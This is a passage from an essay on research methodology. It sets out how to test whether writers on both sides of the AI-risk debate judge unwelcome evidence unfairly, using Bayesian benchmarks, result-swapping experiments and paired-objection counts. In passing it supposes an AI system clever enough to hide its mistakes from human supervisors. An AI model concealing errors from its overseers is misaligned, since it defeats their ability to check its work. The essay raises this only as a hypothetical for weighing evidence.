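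Koehler ran one experiment with advanced graduate students in the sciences and another with practicing scientists on opposite sides of the dispute over extrasensory perception. In both, participants rated a report's quality higher when it agreed with their beliefs. The difference was larger for overall judgments of quality than for specific ones, such as whether the randomization was adequate. This fits the Bayesian defense, because a surprising result is a reason to suspect a flaw but doesn't show where the flaw is. An auditor should therefore be more suspicious of uneven specific objections than of uneven general doubt.

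Among the graduate students, those with stronger prior beliefs showed a larger effect. A Bayesian reader would show the same pattern, but so might someone defending a cherished opinion.

#### Why these experiments don't reveal motives

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that swapping a result often changes whether people expected it as well as whether they like it. The reader in the first example has no stake in the answer, yet her ratings of 79% and 46% would look like bias in any of these experiments. Masnick and Zimmerman, in *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, asked 94 people to state a belief about a study's outcome before they read the report. Those whose belief the study confirmed rated its method more highly, so expectation alone may be enough to produce the effect.

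Tappin and colleagues make the same criticism of experiments that attribute one statement to different parties, since knowing who endorses a claim can change how plausible it seems. The false-label test is still valid for an audit's coders, because they only have to decide whether a passage contains an objection. If a code changes with the label, it is unreliable whatever the reason.

*Of preferences and priors* describes four studies with 4,010 participants that used blinded ratings as a benchmark. Some people judged a study's quality before learning whether its result suited their politics, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who already knew. The comparison separates undue leniency toward welcome results from undue harshness toward unwelcome ones, but it doesn't by itself separate motive from expectation. The Bayesian reader would give the study 70% blind, 79%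 if its result matched her expectations and 46% if it didn't. Her rating drops much further than it rises, so a harsher reaction to unwelcome results isn't proof of partisanship.

### A result-swapping experiment for AI-risk writers

An auditor could recruit writers from both camps and show them an invented study in which 300 office workers supervise an AI system for a month. In one version the workers catch 80% of the planted mistakes, and in the other they catch 20%. Everything else is the same. The experiment would run as follows:

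1. Each writer says what result they expect, how sure they are, and what share of such studies they think are sound.
2. The auditor assigns each writer one version at random.
3. The writer rates the study's soundness from 0 to 100 and lists its weaknesses.
4. The writer says how far the result has changed their view.
5. Coders who don't know which version the writer saw count the weaknesses.

A separate group would rate the method without seeing any result. The auditor can put each writer's first answers into the Bayesian formula and compare the predicted ratings with the actual ones. If the formula predicts ratings of 79 and 46 for the two versions but the writers give them 85 and 30, the formula accounts for only 33 points of the 55-point gap.

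People may misjudge their own confidence, so the auditor also needs a control for surprise. Each writer could read a second study on an unrelated subject, such as whether naps improve memory, with a result they have said would surprise them just as much. A writer who marks down the nap study by 10 points and the AI study by 25 is reacting to more than surprise. The extra 15 points could still come from knowing more about AI and so spotting more flaws, which is why the coded lists of weaknesses matter.

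Writers may also hope for a result they don't expect. Many proponents would be relieved to learn that people can supervise AI, even though the finding would weaken their case. The auditor should therefore ask which result writers hope for and whether they have publicly argued for either one. If proponents who expect supervision to fail but hope it succeeds still rate evidence of failure more highly, wishful thinking can't be the reason, but a wish to protect their reputation could be.

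If ratings typically vary by about 25 points, detecting a 10-point difference takes about 100 writers for each version in each camp, or 400 in all. At the response rate Field got in his survey, that means 4,000 invitations. Showing each writer several studies would reduce the number of writers needed. The auditor must tell the writers afterwards that the studies were invented, or some might cite them.

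Even a clear result would show only how writers judge studies in private. They might be fairer in print, where opponents can answer them, or less fair because they are trying to win.

### Other innocent explanations

#### Differences in quality

If the studies a camp finds unwelcome are worse, adjusting for the quality benchmark accounts only for the flaws it measures, and the camp's writers may have noticed others. Writers outside both camps provide a further check. Suppose skeptics object to 10% of welcome results and 35% of unwelcome ones, an odds ratio of 4.8. If psychologists and economists who have never written about AI risk object to 10% and 20% of the same results, their odds ratio is 2.25. Poor quality could then account for about half of the skeptics' ratio, leaving a ratio of 2.2 unexplained. The comparison should use documents of a similar genre, because academics reviewing their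 own field will raise more objections of every kind.

Politics may affect judgments of weak studies more than judgments of strong ones. Choi's 2025 preprint *How Politics Percolates Through Science Assessment* (cited by Furnas and Wang as *Partisan bias and the resilience of high-quality science*) examined the journal articles that government reviewers assessed when setting US limits on air pollutants. The reviewers' assessments favored the presidential administration's position. Their judgments of low-quality studies were more open to partisan bias, while those of high-quality studies were relatively unaffected.

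Prior beliefs could produce some of this pattern. If the Bayesian reader thinks 95% of studies with a certain design are sound, her ratings for agreeing and disagreeing results are 97% and 87%, a gap of only 10 points. But the evidence on air pollution doesn't change when a new president takes office, so a shift at that moment is harder to explain by prior beliefs than any of the laboratory results, though new officials may bring different beliefs.

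An AI-risk auditor should therefore estimate treatment asymmetry separately for strong and weak studies. An audit of only the famous studies that both camps cite could find very little asymmetry, because those studies are the hardest to dismiss. Furnas and Wang found that papers cited by both parties are unusually prominent in science, and they describe this as consistent with Choi's finding. But prominence is not the same as quality, and Choi has since retitled the paper to refer to "high-impact" studies.

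#### Distance from advanced AI

A camp would have good reason to raise more external-validity objections to unwelcome results if those came from student laboratories and the welcome ones came from power plants. The auditor can hide each study's result from raters, ask them to judge how far its setting is from the one in the author's argument, and then compare only studies at a similar distance.

A quicker check is whether a camp's replication and design objections are as lopsided as its external-validity objections. If they are, distance can't be the whole explanation, because it gives no reason to say that an experiment would fail to replicate or that it measured the wrong thing.

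The same distance between the system studied and the system at issue can also matter more for one result than for another. If people miss the mistakes of simple software, they will probably also miss those of a system clever enough to hide them, but catching the simple software's mistakes is weaker evidence that they could catch the clever system's. A proponent could reasonably object to a finding that people catch the mistakes and not to a finding that they miss them, so the expert panel has to decide separately for each result whether an objection weakens it.

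#### Replying to opponents

Anyone writing a rebuttal has to discuss the opponent's evidence and say what is wrong with it. The auditor has already marked the documents written as rebuttals and can now separate them from the rest.

| Documents | Objections to welcome results | Objections to unwelcome results | Odds ratio for treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttals | 4 of 40 (10%) | 40 of 80 (50%) | 9.0 |
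| Everything else | 16 of 160 (10%) | 6 of 60 (10%) | 1.0 |
| **All** | **20 of 200 (10%)** | **46 of 140 (33%)** | **4.4** |

This camp is even-handed except when it is arguing with someone, so the combined figure of 4.4 overstates how unequal its scrutiny usually is. But rebuttals can still be unfair. Their writers also cite evidence of their own, and if it has the same faults they criticize in their opponents' evidence, the duty to reply doesn't excuse them from mentioning those faults.

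#### Not knowing the literature

Ignorance mainly affects which studies an author cites. An author who doesn't know the research on, say, trust in machines should miss welcome and unwelcome studies alike. One who cites eight of ten welcome experiments and none of ten equally prominent unwelcome ones must have another reason, though that reason could be that they learned about the subject entirely from allies.

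Forum posts sometimes show that an author knew about a contrary experiment. If a reader linked to it in the comments and the author replied, the author can't claim ignorance of it in later posts. The auditor could also run an experiment by sending half of the authors a neutral summary of the studies they had missed. If those authors later began to cite unwelcome studies about as often as welcome ones, ignorance was probably the main reason for the omissions. This would take years, and some authors would never write about the subject again.

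### Comparing an author's two passages

The most direct test for a double standard is to check whether authors apply their own objections consistently. Suppose a proponent's essay contains these two invented passages. On page 3:

> The trial in which clerks caught the software's mistakes took place at a single insurance company, so it is no guide to anyone else. It also lasted only two weeks, and people get careless over months.

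And on page 7:

> People don't keep watch over software for long. In a trial with bank clerks, half had stopped checking its work within two weeks.

The panel asks whether each of the author's objections to the insurance trial would weaken the bank trial as much. The objection that the trial covered only one company would, since the second trial took place at a single bank, so the author has been inconsistent. The objection about length weakens the bank trial less, because two weeks may be too short to show that people stay careful but was long enough for half the bank clerks to become careless.

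The surprise defense doesn't justify this author's unequal treatment of the two trials. She may be entitled to think the insurance trial is less likely to be sound, but her stated reason for dismissing it applies to both. Study quality, genre or a generally critical temperament can't explain the difference either, since the trials share the flaw and she wrote both passages in the same essay.

The writer may simply have cut a sentence about the bank, so the auditor collects many pairs of studies, one welcome and one unwelcome, to which the same objection applies equally. The auditor then counts how often a writer raises the objection only against the unwelcome study, and how often only against the welcome one. This invented example has 60 pairs, each from a different writer.

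| | Raised against the unwelcome study | Not raised against the unwelcome study |
|---|---|---|
| **Raised against the welcome study** | 10 | 6 |
| **Not raised against the welcome study** | 24 | 20 |

The 10 authors who raised the objection against both studies and the 20 who raised it against neither were consistent. The other 30 raised it against only one study. Cuts for space should have affected both sides about equally, so about 15 authors should have raised it against each study. Instead, 24 raised it only against the unwelcome study and six only against the welcome one, a ratio of 4. If authors dropped objections without regard to whom the study helped, a split at least this uneven in either direction would occur in about one in 700 such audits.

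The panel should choose the pairs from the list of fair objections it made before seeing any essays. It should also record whether each flaw is obvious from the abstract, because an author who read only the abstract may not have known that the bank trial involved a single bank. A sentence that covers both studies, such as "all these trials took place at one company", counts as raising the objection against both.

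Many documents will contain no usable pair, including any by authors who never mention unwelcome studies. The test works best for long essays and books that discuss evidence on both sides. Their authors may be fairer than most, so a ratio of 4 among them would probably understate the double standard in the camp as a whole.
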